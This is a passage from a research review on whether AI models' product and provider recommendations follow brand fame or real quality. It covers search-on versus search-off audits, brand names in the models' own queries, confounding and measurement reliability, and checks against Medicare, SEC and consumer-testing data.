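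How the language model is used may explain some of the disagreement. In *EchoTrace* (2026), popularity bias grew when language models wrote extra data for a conventional recommender. It stayed level or fell slightly when a model made the recommendations itself. However, 4% to 13% of the items in those lists were unreliable or did not exist, and invented items can make a list look more diverse than it is.

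### Two meanings of "popular"

Malthouse and colleagues report very limited evidence of popularity bias, while Monaco and colleagues report that it is persistent. They disagree mostly because they define "popularity" differently. Malthouse's team means salience in surveys and calls search interest a form of "marketplace visibility", whereas Monaco's team means the number of Google searches. Searches are the one measure they share, and both found that brands with more searches receive more recommendations.

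Neither result concerns sales. Monaco's team calls popular brands "market-dominant" but did not measure revenue or market share. A brand can attract many searches because people are curious about it or because it has just recalled a product.

The two measures of search interest also differ. Monaco's team counted Italian searches for the brand name alone, while Malthouse's team used American searches that combined the brand with the product, such as "Philips" with "coffee maker". Including the product may help explain why search interest predicted the lists better than salience did. BrandZ covers broad categories such as home appliances, so people may readily think of Philips because of its other appliances but rarely search for its coffee makers. The team did not test this explanation.

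The studies also compare recommendations with different benchmarks. Monaco's team counts any tendency to mention much-searched brands more often as bias, which implies a benchmark of equal treatment. The team found such a tendency, but it was small. A brand with ten times as many searches appeared in only about 0.9 more answers per 100. At that rate, if one brand appeared in 1% of answers, a rival with ten times its searches would appear in about 1.9%, whereas recommendations in proportion to searches would put the rival at 10%. The same data therefore show a bias towards popular brands relative to equal mentions, but a bias against them relative to their share of searches.

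## Whether web search corrects what the model remembers

The evidence so far suggests that web search changes which brands an assistant names, but that those brands are about as famous as the ones it names without search. It is less clear whether the cause is the model's memory or the web favouring the same brands. If the fetched pages decide which brands the assistant names, the model's memory should matter much less once search is on, and the little-known Ardmoor should appear whenever reviewers like its drill.

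### The same tilt with search on and off

The most direct comparison is the audit by Monaco and colleagues. They based 80 questions that named no brand on what Italians type into Google, with 20 each on sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. They put every question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity ten times with search on and ten times with it off. They then repeated the whole process with each of three short descriptions of the buyer placed before the question, such as a parent who has just taken up sport and wants to spend as little as possible. They collected all 19,200 answers on one day in October 2026.

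A brand entered the analysis of a market if at least one system mentioned it five times, which gave 1,176 brands. The team fitted a straight line relating brands' mention rates to the logarithm of their monthly Google searches. On that line, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with web search off and 0.89 more with it on, a difference of 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.07).

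These slopes look small because most of the 1,176 brands rarely appear. The advantage is easier to see relative to the average brand. Among brands whose official website the team had identified, the most-searched fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times the average number of mentions or links to their own sites when web search was on, depending on the system. That is roughly 28% to 56% of the total, compared with the 20% they would receive if all brands were treated equally.

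The overall slope also hides differences between markets. The table shows each slope with search off and then on.

| Market | GPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.71 → 1.52 | 2.95 → 3.25 | 0.06 → 0.97 |
| Fashion and beauty | 1.09 → 0.91 | 1.11 → 1.08 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Sport | 1.41 → 1.10 | 1.38 → 1.38 | 0.79 → 0.45 |
| Travel | 0.70 → 0.54 | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| All four | 0.94 → 0.86 | 1.34 → 1.37 | 0.34 → 0.43 |

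Four of the twelve changes are statistically significant. Web search strengthened the tilt in insurance on GPT and Perplexity, and weakened it in travel on GPT and in sport on Perplexity. Without search, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, so its slope there had to be close to zero. Once it could read web pages, it named insurers and the much-searched ones gained most, so the tilt there probably came more from the pages than from memory.

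Gemini searched in fewer than half the calls where search was available, so its figures understate the effect of search. The slope was 0.95 in the calls where it searched and 1.34 with search off, which is the audit's best evidence that search can weaken the tilt toward fame. But Gemini chose when to search, and it may have searched mainly on questions where fame matters less anyway.

Describing the buyer had a larger effect than turning on search. The slope was 0.98 for questions that didn't describe the buyer. It fell to 0.80 and 0.85 with two of the three descriptions, and to 0.89 with the third, which was not a significant change. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description gives the model a budget and a need to match, which makes it less likely to list the best-known names.

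Search can change which brands are listed while barely changing the slope, for example by replacing Nike with Adidas in half the answers. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* measured the change in the lists. In August 2026, Graphite, a firm that builds AI marketing tools, asked ChatGPT 100 comparison questions, such as "What is a good free scheduler?" It collected 100 answers per question with ChatGPT free to decide whether to search and 100 with search forced. When free to decide, ChatGPT searched in 58% of answers. For the questions on which it never searched by itself, forcing a search changed a brand's inclusion rate by 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 from chance alone. The average doesn't distinguish increases from decreases, so it doesn't show whether famous or obscure brands gained.

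### Brand names in the assistant's own queries

The model writes its first search query before it has read any page. If that query names a brand the user did not mention, the brand must come from the model's memory or from what the operator adds, such as a location or earlier chats.

For *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, the search consultant Mohanadasan read ChatGPT's search queries in the data it sends to the browser. When he asked for the best AI note-taking app, ChatGPT's first query already named Granola, Notion AI, Otter, Fireflies, Fathom, Mem and Limitless. ChatGPT then ran nine more searches, many restricted to the website of one of these products. In 21 of 27 conversations, the first query named brands he had not typed.

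The names changed between runs, however. The first query about web hosting included four hosting companies on one run, but a review site and no hosting company on the next. The data also come from a single paid account in Dubai over two days in July 2026, and most of the questions concerned software. A query about travel insurance included an Emirati insurer, although Mohanadasan had not said where he lived, so information about the account may have supplied some of the names. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded a search agency and a keyword tool and made a browser extension that displays these queries.

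Larger samples give lower rates. The visibility firm Genezio captured 220,000 of ChatGPT's query fan-outs, the searches it generates from a user's prompt, and found a brand the user had not mentioned in 11.9% of them. geoSurge, another visibility firm, asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 66 questions from American buyers, repeating each one 60 times. According to Search Engine Land's *AI models favor familiar brands in search*, 31% of the resulting 13,281 searches contained a company name.

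*What Drives AI Citations?* compares American home internet, where a few large brands dominate, with software that helps architects and builders write proposals, where most vendors are small. The team runs the platform that collected the answers, and replayed the questions to see the search queries.

| Source | System | Unit counted | Share with a brand name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohanadasan | ChatGPT | First query of a conversation | 78% |
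| Search Engine Land | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Every search | 31% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?*, home internet | GPT-5.4 nano | Every query | 28% |
| Genezio | ChatGPT | Query fan-out | 11.9% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?*, home internet | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Every query | 5% |
| *What Drives AI Citations?*, proposal software | GPT-5.4 nano | Every query | 3% |

The rows differ in system, market and unit, so the spread from 3% to 78% does not measure disagreement. The two GPT-5.4 nano rows can be compared, and the share falls from 28% to 3% between them, probably because the model had few names to write in. Without searching, it named the large internet providers for 61% to 72% of the questions, but the small software vendors for only 2% to 16%.

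Fame makes a similar difference within a market. When GPT answered travel questions in the audit by Monaco and colleagues, its first search query already named 45% of the brands it later mentioned from the most-searched fifth, compared with 7% of those from the least-searched fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. GPT therefore adds mostly famous brands to its queries from memory, and does so much more in some markets than in others.

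All these rates may soon be out of date. The visibility firm Searchable reports that the number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose overnight in August 2026 from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. The firm could not tell whether ChatGPT was reading more pages or only listing more of those it read. In Mohanadasan's captures, the number of searches per answer fell from twelve to four in the same month.

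### Whether the remembered name causes the recommendation

Brands that ChatGPT names in its search queries reach the answer far more often. Mohanadasan counted 119 such brands, and 68.9% of them appeared in the answer. Of the 515 brands that ChatGPT fetched but never named in a query, 2.1% did. A caption in Rijo's (2026) news report, *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often*, links the 68.9% to the first query, but the count covers every query in a conversation. A brand that ChatGPT found on a web page and then looked up by name therefore counts as "named", which inflates the gap. Rijo reports that Mohanadasan changed his article's title after more tests because some brands that never appeared in a query still reached the answer and even became the recommendation.

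geoSurge found a smaller gap at an earlier step. Gemini searched for brands among the ten best remembered 55.7% of the time, and for other brands 17.4% of the time. However, PinMeTo's *AI models search for the brands they already remember* points out that geoSurge measured memory on different models from the one whose searches it counted. The result can't show that a model's own memory drives its searches, and geoSurge calls it an association. Gemini also searched for the payment company Lemon Squeezy, which was absent from the measured memory. *What Drives AI Citations?* avoids the mismatch by testing the same model twice. GPT wrote a brand into its queries in 67% of cases when it had also recommended that brand without search, and in 11% of cases otherwise.

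Even a perfect association would not show what caused the recommendation. Suppose GPT remembers DeWalt, includes the name in its query and then recommends the brand. Nearly every article about drills also mentions DeWalt, so GPT might have recommended it after searching for "best cordless drill" alone. DeWalt's fame, or the quality of its drills, could explain the memory, the query and the articles. To find out whether the name in the query mattered, a researcher would have to delete it, rerun the search and see whether GPT still recommends DeWalt. None of these studies reports such a test.

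Monaco and colleagues found that answers with more similar queries also named more similar brands. When they removed the brand names from the queries and repeated the analysis, the slope for GPT fell only from 3.57 to 3.05. The rest of a query's wording, such as its price terms, is therefore also associated with which brands are named. This is some evidence that the web pages matter, although the result is observational.

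Other researchers have checked whether the web pages name the brands that the model mentions. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that for 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of a brand that was not in the question, no cited page named the brand. ChatGPT may have remembered those names, or it may have found them on pages it did not cite, since it consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Of the answers about home internet, 31% cited nothing. Monaco and colleagues checked only answers that involved a search, and found the brand's name in at least one returned source for 95.5% of GPT's mentions and 60.9% of Gemini's. Another 24.9% of Gemini's mentions could not be verified. Even when a source names the brand, the model may not have taken the name from it.

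*Some Brands On ChatGPT's Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) reports on a Graphite comparison. Brands that ChatGPT rarely named without search also appeared less often when it searched, even when the cited pages covered them. The model's weak memory of these brands could explain this, but weak coverage could explain it equally well, since an article can praise one drill for a page and list another in its last line.

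ChatGPT Search and Google's AI Mode often choose different top brands even when they cite the same page. They did so in 53% of the 9,854 such pairs of answers matched by Parse (2026), a visibility firm. Much of this disagreement may be ordinary variation, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that a single system changes its first item about a third of the time when a question is repeated. The two systems had also read other pages, which may have contributed.

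The clearest sign that web pages matter comes from the proposal software market. When ChatGPT cited an outside page that named one of the small vendors, the odds that the answer named that vendor were almost 40 times as high as without such a page. For the home internet brands, the odds were about four times as high. Search also made more difference for the small vendors when the team used a single fixed score for each brand to predict which of two brands the model would rank higher. For the small vendors, the scores were right 64% of the time from memory and about 80% with search, compared with 50% for random guessing. For the large internet providers, they were right about 75% of the time either way. Search seems to give the model a stable ranking of brands when it had none from memory, and otherwise to leave its ranking mostly unchanged.

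### Small brands that the search never reaches

Every brand in the audit by Monaco and colleagues had already appeared in several answers, so the audit provides little evidence about firms that assistants never name. In *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) started instead from a catalogue of 533 brands in 19 sectors, mostly software, services and consumer products. All four authors work at the company Unusual, and the paper ends with marketing advice.

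They sorted the brands into five tiers of prominence, meaning how likely a brand is to appear on a "best of" list, not how much it sells. The top tiers came from rankings by the review site G2 and the research firm Gartner, and the bottom ones from lists of start-ups and national company registers. They then tested 215 buyers' questions in about 37,000 runs, mainly on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each brand in the relevant sector, they recorded whether it came up during the search and whether the answer mentioned or recommended it.

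The first two columns of figures in the table come from Claude at its higher reasoning setting with its built-in search. The last column pools all runs, including some that used other search tools.

| Tier | Example | Surfaced, per relevant question | Recommended once surfaced | Brands that ever surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce | 77% | 40% | 100% |
| Challengers | Pipedrive | 60% | 47% | 100% |
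| Mid-market | Copper | 23% | 35% | 88% |
| Specialists | Wrike | 8% | 25% | 52% |
| Regional firms | BrightPay | 3% | 13% | 48% |

Multiplying the two rates gives a leader about a 31% chance of being recommended and a specialist about 2%. Most of that fifteenfold gap arises before the model compares products, because leaders surface nearly ten times as often as specialists. Once both have surfaced, a leader is only 1.6 times as likely to be recommended.

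Fame did not guarantee a recommendation at the later step. Across the four main set-ups, leaders were recommended in 25% to 41% of the cases where they had surfaced, and challengers in 37% to 52%. A model that just repeated the most familiar name would have favored the leaders. However, several leaders often compete for the same few places, which may lower the rate for each.

About half of the specialists and regional firms did not appear in any run. Some of them did not suit the question, but Jack and colleagues treated a brand as relevant if its sector matched. Payroll software for British firms could therefore count as missing from an answer to an American. They also did not measure quality. Follow-up questions made no real difference. In 750 four-turn conversations with GPT-5.4 mini, a simulated buyer mostly asked about brands that the first answer had named.

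The study also counts a brand as "surfaced" if it appears in the model's own search queries. Salesforce, for example, could surface because a page mentioned it or because the model put it in a query from memory. The study finds that small brands drop out at the search stage, but it cannot show whether the model left them out of its queries or the search tool failed to find them.

Jack and colleagues replaced the models' built-in search with Exa, which matches pages by meaning, or Brave, a conventional keyword search. Of the specialists that appeared at all, 60% appeared only with Exa or Brave, compared with 14% of the leaders. The models' memory was the same whichever tool they used, so the difference suggests that the built-in searches miss many small firms that other tools can find. The 60% is probably too high, because a brand that appears only once or twice in thousands of runs may do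 so with one tool by luck.

### Experiments that could separate memory from pages

The cleanest test would randomly change the fetched pages before the model reads them, for example by swapping the names DeWalt and Ardmoor throughout the pages in half the runs. If Ardmoor then takes DeWalt's place in the answers, the model is relying on the pages. If DeWalt keeps its place even though it now has Ardmoor's worse reviews, the model is relying on memory. Researchers could also run each of the assistant's queries with and without the brand names in them to measure the query's effect separately.

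Existing studies cover parts of this test. *What Gets Cited* (2026) reports 252,000 trials in which six models received two sources that differed in one feature of their content. The team swapped the order of the sources to cancel the effect of position. They also hid the brand names, so a test of memory would have to restore them. Monaco and colleagues swapped real brand names, but on product pages supplied to the models, with search off.

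*What Drives AI Citations?* describes an experiment that comes closer. The researchers gave the models five product profiles, each with an outside excerpt, and either masked or revealed the brand names. On ChatGPT's model, revealing the name of Spectrum, a cable company, cut its product's rate of reaching the top three by 33 percentage points. Revealing Google Fiber's name raised its product's rate by 12 points across the tests. Even when the researchers told the models that the names were random and carried no information, one profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. This is good causal evidence that what a model remembers still affects its rankings even when it has documents to read. The Spectrum result also shows that being remembered can hurt a brand, since the questions were about fibre internet and the model associates Spectrum with cable.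 But the models were small, and the researchers supplied the candidates, so the experiment tested how models rank products, not which products they consider.

To study market entry, Monaco and colleagues propose tracking brands founded after a model's training ended. If an assistant names one of these brands, the name must have come from the search. Researchers could compare these firms with older ones that have similar reviews, prices and press coverage. If the new firms appeared as often as the older ones, the information available through search would be enough to get a brand recommended. Good matches would be hard to find because young firms rarely have many reviews.

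Researchers could also compare a model with its updated version, if the developer keeps the old one available. They could ask both versions the same questions in the same week and give them the same fetched pages. If memory matters, the new version should recommend brands that were added to its training data more often than the old one does. The versions would differ in other ways too, so researchers would need to compare these brands' gains with those of brands that were already in the old version's training data. With the OLMo models, whose training text Mozafari and colleagues searched, they could also count how often each brand's name had been added.

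## Whether quality can be measured apart from prominence

Knowing how much of an answer came from the model's memory and how much from web pages would not show whether either source follows quality, because good products are often famous. A model that responds only to fame will therefore often recommend good products. Monaco and colleagues accept that this limits any audit, and note that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. To separate quality from fame, researchers need a measure of quality that fame has not shaped, and few such measures exist.

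### How quality turns into fame

Quality can raise sales, sales bring reviews and press coverage, and that writing later enters the training text of new models. The models' recommendations may then lead to more searches and sales, which starts the cycle again. Each step takes time, so what a model learned in training about a company's drills may reflect how good they were five years ago.

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both things a researcher is comparing. The owner of the imaginary Ardmoor might have a large budget that pays for both better motors and advertising. Quality and fame would then rise together without either causing the other. Quality can also confound a study of whether fame leads to recommendations, because it can make a brand famous and also earn a recommendation directly, through a good test result on a page the assistant reads.

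Mediation occurs when one thing affects another through a third, as when good food earns a restaurant more reviews and those reviews get it recommended. Controlling for the number of reviews then removes part of quality's effect. This could explain why *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) found no link between star ratings and entry in the Bali census.

Whether to control for the number of reviews therefore depends on the question. To learn whether an assistant uses information about quality beyond the number of reviews, a researcher should hold that number constant. To learn whether better products get more recommendations overall, the researcher should not control for it. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) points out that confounding and mediation can produce exactly the same correlations,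 so correlations can't show which causal explanation is right. That requires other evidence, such as whether the good test results came before the reviews.

### Recommendations that lead to searches

Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. Studies of AI recommendations often use Google searches to measure a brand's popularity, but people may search for a brand because an assistant recommended it.

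Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, tested this with volunteers who shared their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Both work at Scrunch AI, a visibility firm. They looked at cases where an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had not searched for it, visited its site or viewed it at an online shop in the previous week. They compared the next seven days with three earlier seven-day periods for the same person. The last column of the table shows the change for brands in the same category that the answer did not name. It covers only the answers for which they could make that comparison.

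| Action within seven days | Earlier periods | After the recommendation | Change in points | Change for unnamed brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Visit to the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| Visit to a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | +1.0 | +0.3 |

The 95% interval for the rise in searches is 3.1 to 5.5 points. If a general interest in running watches had caused the rise, searches for the watch brands that the assistant left out should also have risen, but they barely changed. Searches also rose by 3.4 points when the assistant mentioned a brand that the user hadn't named. However, the study didn't assign recommendations at random. Someone who became interested in Garmin that morning might describe a Garmin-like watch to ChatGPT and then search for Garmin regardless of what it recommended. The study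 also didn't record purchases, so it is better evidence that recommendations raise searches than that they raise sales.

Existing interest also leads to mentions. Across all mentions, including passing ones, visits to the brand's own site were already 1.68 points above normal in the three days before the conversation. Many people were asking about brands they already used, so Iannelli and Ai excluded recent visitors.

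If assistants recommend much-searched brands, some of those searches may result from earlier recommendations. The distortion is probably small for Nike, because most people who search for it have not just received a recommendation from ChatGPT. It could be larger for a small brand, where a few hundred extra searches would noticeably change the total. Researchers could reduce the problem by using search figures from before assistants became popular, although those figures would miss newer brands.

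### How fame can make quality look important

An invented example shows how easily quality can seem to matter. Suppose that recommendations depend only on prominence, and that the two have a correlation of 0.8. Quality has a correlation of 0.6 with prominence and no direct effect on recommendations. Quality and recommendations are then correlated only through prominence:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

A researcher who compared laboratory scores with inclusion rates would find this sizeable correlation and might conclude that the assistant recognises good products. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what each shares with a third. For quality (Q), recommendations (R) and prominence (P), the formula is:

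partial correlation = (r(QR) − r(QP) × r(PR)) / √[(1 − r(QP)²) × (1 − r(PR)²)]

With a perfect measure of prominence, the numerator is 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the false effect of quality disappears. Real measures contain noise. Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that reflects the thing it is supposed to measure. If the measure of prominence has a reliability of 0.7, each of its correlations shrinks by a factor of √0.7, or 0.837:

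- Quality with measured prominence: 0.6 × 0.837 = 0.502
- Recommendations with measured prominence: 0.8 × 0.837 = 0.669
- Partial correlation: (0.48 − 0.502 × 0.669) / √[(1 − 0.252) × (1 − 0.448)] = 0.144 / 0.643 = 0.22

The researcher still finds an apparent effect of quality after controlling for prominence. The table shows how this false effect grows as the measure of prominence gets worse.

| Reliability of the prominence measure | False partial correlation |
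|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.48 |

A reliability of 0.7 may be too high. In the OLMo study, Mozafari and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.688 between products' Wikipedia page views and their training exposure. If exposure drives recommendations and a researcher controls for page views instead, the reliability of page views as a measure of exposure is roughly 0.688², or 0.47. The false partial correlation would then be about 0.33. The true reliability could be lower, because the selection of products inflated the 0.688 correlation.

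A larger sample makes the false result look more certain. A partial correlation of 0.22 would not be statistically significant with the 50 brands in Żatuchin's study, but it would be almost eight standard errors from zero with the 1,176 brands in the audit by Monaco and colleagues. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) simulated the problem with samples of 100 people, a confounder correlated at 0.85 with both variables, and a reliability of 0.8 for every measure. The standard test falsely found an effect about 52% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

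*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) reports false-positive rates that approach 100% in large samples. Measuring the confounder more reliably always reduces the false effect if nothing else changes, as in the table above. Westfall and Yarkoni found the highest rates at moderate reliability because, according to Zoh and colleagues, they assumed that the confounder and the supposed cause are equally reliable.

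### Official records on doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and advisers

Government records include measures of quality that do not take into account how well known a provider is. Ibrahim and Zaki used these measures to judge AI recommendations in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, publishes ratings of one to five stars for hospitals and nursing homes, and quality scores for some doctors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, publishes each firm's disclosures of criminal cases, regulatory sanctions and court findings against it.

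In August 2026 the researchers asked models questions such as which doctor in Denver they would pick for a family member. They tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b without web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra with and without it. Terra answered the same 2,010 prompts both ways, so comparing its two sets of answers shows the effect of search. The researchers then looked up each recommended name in the official register for that city. The table shows Terra's results.

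| Provider | Names found, no search | Names found, with search | Official measure | Average in the register | Recommended, no search | Recommended, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% | Quality score | 84.1 | 84.7 | 86.9 |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% | Stars | 3.37 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% | Stars | 2.88 | 3.40 | 4.44 |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% | Firms with a disclosure | 5.1% | 18.3% | 1.7% |

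Without search, GPT invented many of the doctors or put them in the wrong city. Of the doctors' names that the researchers could not find in the right city, 46% belonged to a real clinician elsewhere. The open-weight model did worse, with only 4% of its doctors and 5 of its 9,081 nursing homes in the register. The doctor matches were probably coincidences, because every prompt asked for primary care but only 11.4% of the matched doctors worked in it, close to the national share of 13.5%. Among GPT's matched doctors, 79.9% worked in primary care without search and 97.9% with it.

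City size also affected GPT's answers from memory. It gave real advisory firms 53.4% of the time in the largest third of the areas and 36.6% in the smallest third. For doctors, the rates were 16.3% and 9.5%, but the difference was no longer clearly significant when the researchers accounted for repeated questions about the same city. With search, city size made no detectable difference for doctors, nursing homes or advisory firms.

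Nursing homes are the clearest case of recommendations that follow quality. With search, the homes GPT recommended averaged 1.56 stars above the register average. But 88% of those answers cited a government source, mostly Medicare's comparison site, which displays the star ratings. GPT may have read the same ratings that the researchers later used to judge it. That would help a family choose a home, but it would not show that GPT can recognise a good home when no such rating exists. When GPT answered from memory, the researchers could find only a third of the homes it named, and those were also better than average, by about half a star.

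The hospitals GPT recommended did not differ significantly from the average, with or without search. The doctors' scores looked slightly better with search, but Medicare scores only a selected group of doctors, so Ibrahim and Zaki draw no conclusion from them.

Advisory firms are the most useful case for separating fame from quality, because misconduct can make a firm better known. Without search, 18.3% of GPT's recommendations were for firms with a disclosure, 3.6 times the 5.1% rate among all firms. Much of this gap arose because GPT favoured large firms, which have more disclosures. Among firms with more than 100 employees, 31.5% of those recommended had a disclosure, compared with 22.6% of those in the register. Repeated recommendations of a few firms also raised the overall rate. It fell to 9.0% when the researchers counted each firm once, which was still above the rate for all firms.

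Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that news about sanctions puts a firm's name into training text, and that models retain the name but not the reason for the coverage. They could not inspect that text. The open-weight model's recommendations fit this explanation, since 39.4% of the firms it recommended had a disclosure, compared with the 14.8% expected for firms of their size. Search reversed the pattern for GPT. Large firms fell from 55% to 13% of its recommendations, and the disclosure rate among those large firms also dropped, to 8.8%.

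Search improved quality most where it led to official sources. Government sites' share of citations was highest for nursing homes, followed by advisory firms (21%), hospitals (10%) and doctors (almost zero). But four kinds of provider are too few to establish a pattern, and the study tested only one commercial model. It also didn't measure quality for names missing from the registers, which still made up 29% to 48% of GPT's recommendations with search. Some of those names belonged to real providers with offices in the suburbs, outside the city that the researchers searched.

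### Restaurants with many reviews or high ratings

America has no national register of restaurant quality, so Ibrahim and Zaki used Google Maps star ratings as a rough measure of quality and the number of Google Maps reviews as a measure of visibility. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 216 restaurants from cities' food inspection records, which list every restaurant in operation. The average rating in this sample was 4.42 stars, and the median number of reviews was 357.

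They also collected 241 restaurants that Google Maps displayed for general searches. The table's figures in standard deviations (SD) put ratings and review counts on the same scale.

| Restaurants | Median reviews, relative to sample | Reviews above sample | Stars above sample | Rating above sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, no search | 5.3 times | 1.21 SD | 0.07 | 0.22 SD |
| GPT, no search | 3.6 times | 1.12 SD | 0.10 | 0.32 SD |
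| GPT, with search | 2.9 times | 0.93 SD | 0.11 | 0.35 SD |
| Google Maps results | 4.8 times | 1.18 SD | 0.17 | 0.51 SD |

All the AI recommendations stood out much more for their number of reviews than for their ratings, and search narrowed the difference only slightly. Google Maps results favoured much-reviewed restaurants somewhat more strongly than GPT did, which suggests that this preference is not unique to language models. The Google Maps results also had slightly higher ratings.

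These results do not show that the models chose restaurants because of their reviews, since good food also brings in reviews. The small difference in ratings would be good evidence that food quality doesn't explain the choices only if ratings measured it well.

### Why star ratings are a poor measure of quality

*Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings with test scores from the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and air filters. The product with the higher Amazon rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). Chance alone would give 50%. Ratings also did not predict the resale value of used products, which should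 be higher for products that last.

Many average ratings come from too few buyers, and buyers rarely compare products side by side under the same conditions. A person who owns one smoke alarm can report that it was easy to install, but may never find out how quickly it detects a fire. When two products performed equally well, buyers also tended to give the more expensive or premium-brand one a higher rating. A star rating therefore partly reflects the fame that researchers want to separate from quality.

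Ratings can also create fame. Pitenin cites research in which an extra star on the review site Yelp raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. A café that gets a few generous early reviews may attract more customers, who then write more reviews, even if the café next door is just as good.

If ratings and test scores both follow a normal distribution, the chance that they agree about a pair of products is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so the 57% figure implies a correlation r of about 0.22. If Google's restaurant ratings were just as weakly related to the quality of the food, a model that chose restaurants a full standard deviation better than average would pick ones with ratings only 0.22 standard deviations above average, the same as the open-weight model's figure. Ratings may well reflect quality better for restaurants than for smoke alarms, since diners can at least judge the taste. But the small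 difference in ratings is still weak evidence that the models ignored quality.

A poor measure of quality can also make fame look too important. In the reverse of the earlier example, recommendations depend only on quality, with a correlation of 0.8, and prominence has a correlation of 0.6 with quality but no effect of its own. Prominence and recommendations again have a correlation of 0.48. If a researcher controls for star ratings that have a correlation of 0.22 with quality, the control has a reliability of only about 0.05, and the false effect of prominence falls only from 0.48 to 0.47. A study that finds an effect of fame after controlling for ratings like these has therefore hardly controlled for quality.

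Consumer Reports' laboratory scores depend on how much weight it gives each test, and a buyer who wants a quiet vacuum cleaner may not share its priorities. A language model can also read written reviews, which contain details that the average rating leaves out. The comparison is ten years old, so the relationship may have changed.

### Checking recommendations against independent tests

Some researchers check whether a recommendation meets a stated requirement instead of scoring overall quality. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) took 149 Reddit requests for a car with a particular drivetrain or transmission. They checked 3,129 answers from seven models against official vehicle records and manufacturers' specifications, and confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 did not. GPT-5 and Claude Opus had no confirmed failures, while Mistral-14B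 had 17 in 447 answers.

That left 88% of the answers without a clear verdict, often because the researchers could not establish the exact version of the car. Headphones were easier to check, and the researchers confirmed that 795 of 924 answers had the right type of connection. Quality is hard to measure for the same reason, since laboratories test particular products while assistants often name only a brand. A score for one DeWalt drill is little help in judging an answer that recommends "DeWalt".

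Another possible benchmark is what Reddit users recommended to the same person. The models' picks matched a product mentioned in the Reddit replies in only 15% to 27% of answers, depending on the model and the product. But when Hallak and colleagues showed six models the car each had recommended beside one from the replies, without saying where either came from, the models consistently chose the Reddit car in only 2% to 6.5% of cases. Neither result measures quality, because people on Reddit may favour familiar brands and a model may repeat its own mistakes when it judges its own recommendation.

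Consumer organisations have compared AI recommendations with their own tests, but only informally. *AI told us to buy these 8 products* (Morgan) describes how the British organisation Which? asked an early free version of ChatGPT for products in 20 categories. Which? judged that fewer than half of the searches it analysed gave a good set of recommendations. The recommended soundbars had an average test score of 53% and the cordless vacuum cleaners 58%. ChatGPT also recommended a child car seat that had been the subject of a Which? safety alert after a poor crash test. The eight worst picks included products from well-known brands, such as JBL and Canon, but also a vacuum cleaner from the much less famous Vytronix.

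The Australian organisation CHOICE did a similar check of ChatGPT and Meta AI in October 2024. According to CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, ChatGPT "highly recommended" a robot vacuum cleaner that scored 25% for picking up pet hair. Meta AI suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests, although both sellers disputed those results.

Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?* tested more recent AI models by asking the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the most reliable three-row SUV. Their answers almost always included the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which Consumer Reports also considers very reliable, but they also listed several cars that were nowhere near the top of its ratings. Gemini gave the Lexus GX's Consumer Reports reliability score as a perfect 100, when it was actually 46. An assistant may therefore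 try to use independent test results and get them wrong.

These checks show that assistants sometimes recommend bad products, but not whether they do so more often than chance or fame would predict. Which? and CHOICE mostly describe the worst picks, and none of the three organisations reports how the recommended products compared with all the products it tested. All three offer their own reviews as the better alternative, so they have an interest in the result.

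A stronger test would use every drill a laboratory had scored as the competitive set and ask assistants the same open question many times. Researchers could then see whether the drills' inclusion rates followed their test scores, their search volumes or both. Drills like the imaginary Fennick and Ardmoor, whose quality and fame differ widely, would be the most informative. Asking the questions before the laboratory published its scores would prevent the assistants from reading the results, as GPT may have done with nursing homes. If the assistants still favoured the better drills among equally famous ones, this would be good evidence that they can identify quality for themselves.

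### What each research design can separate

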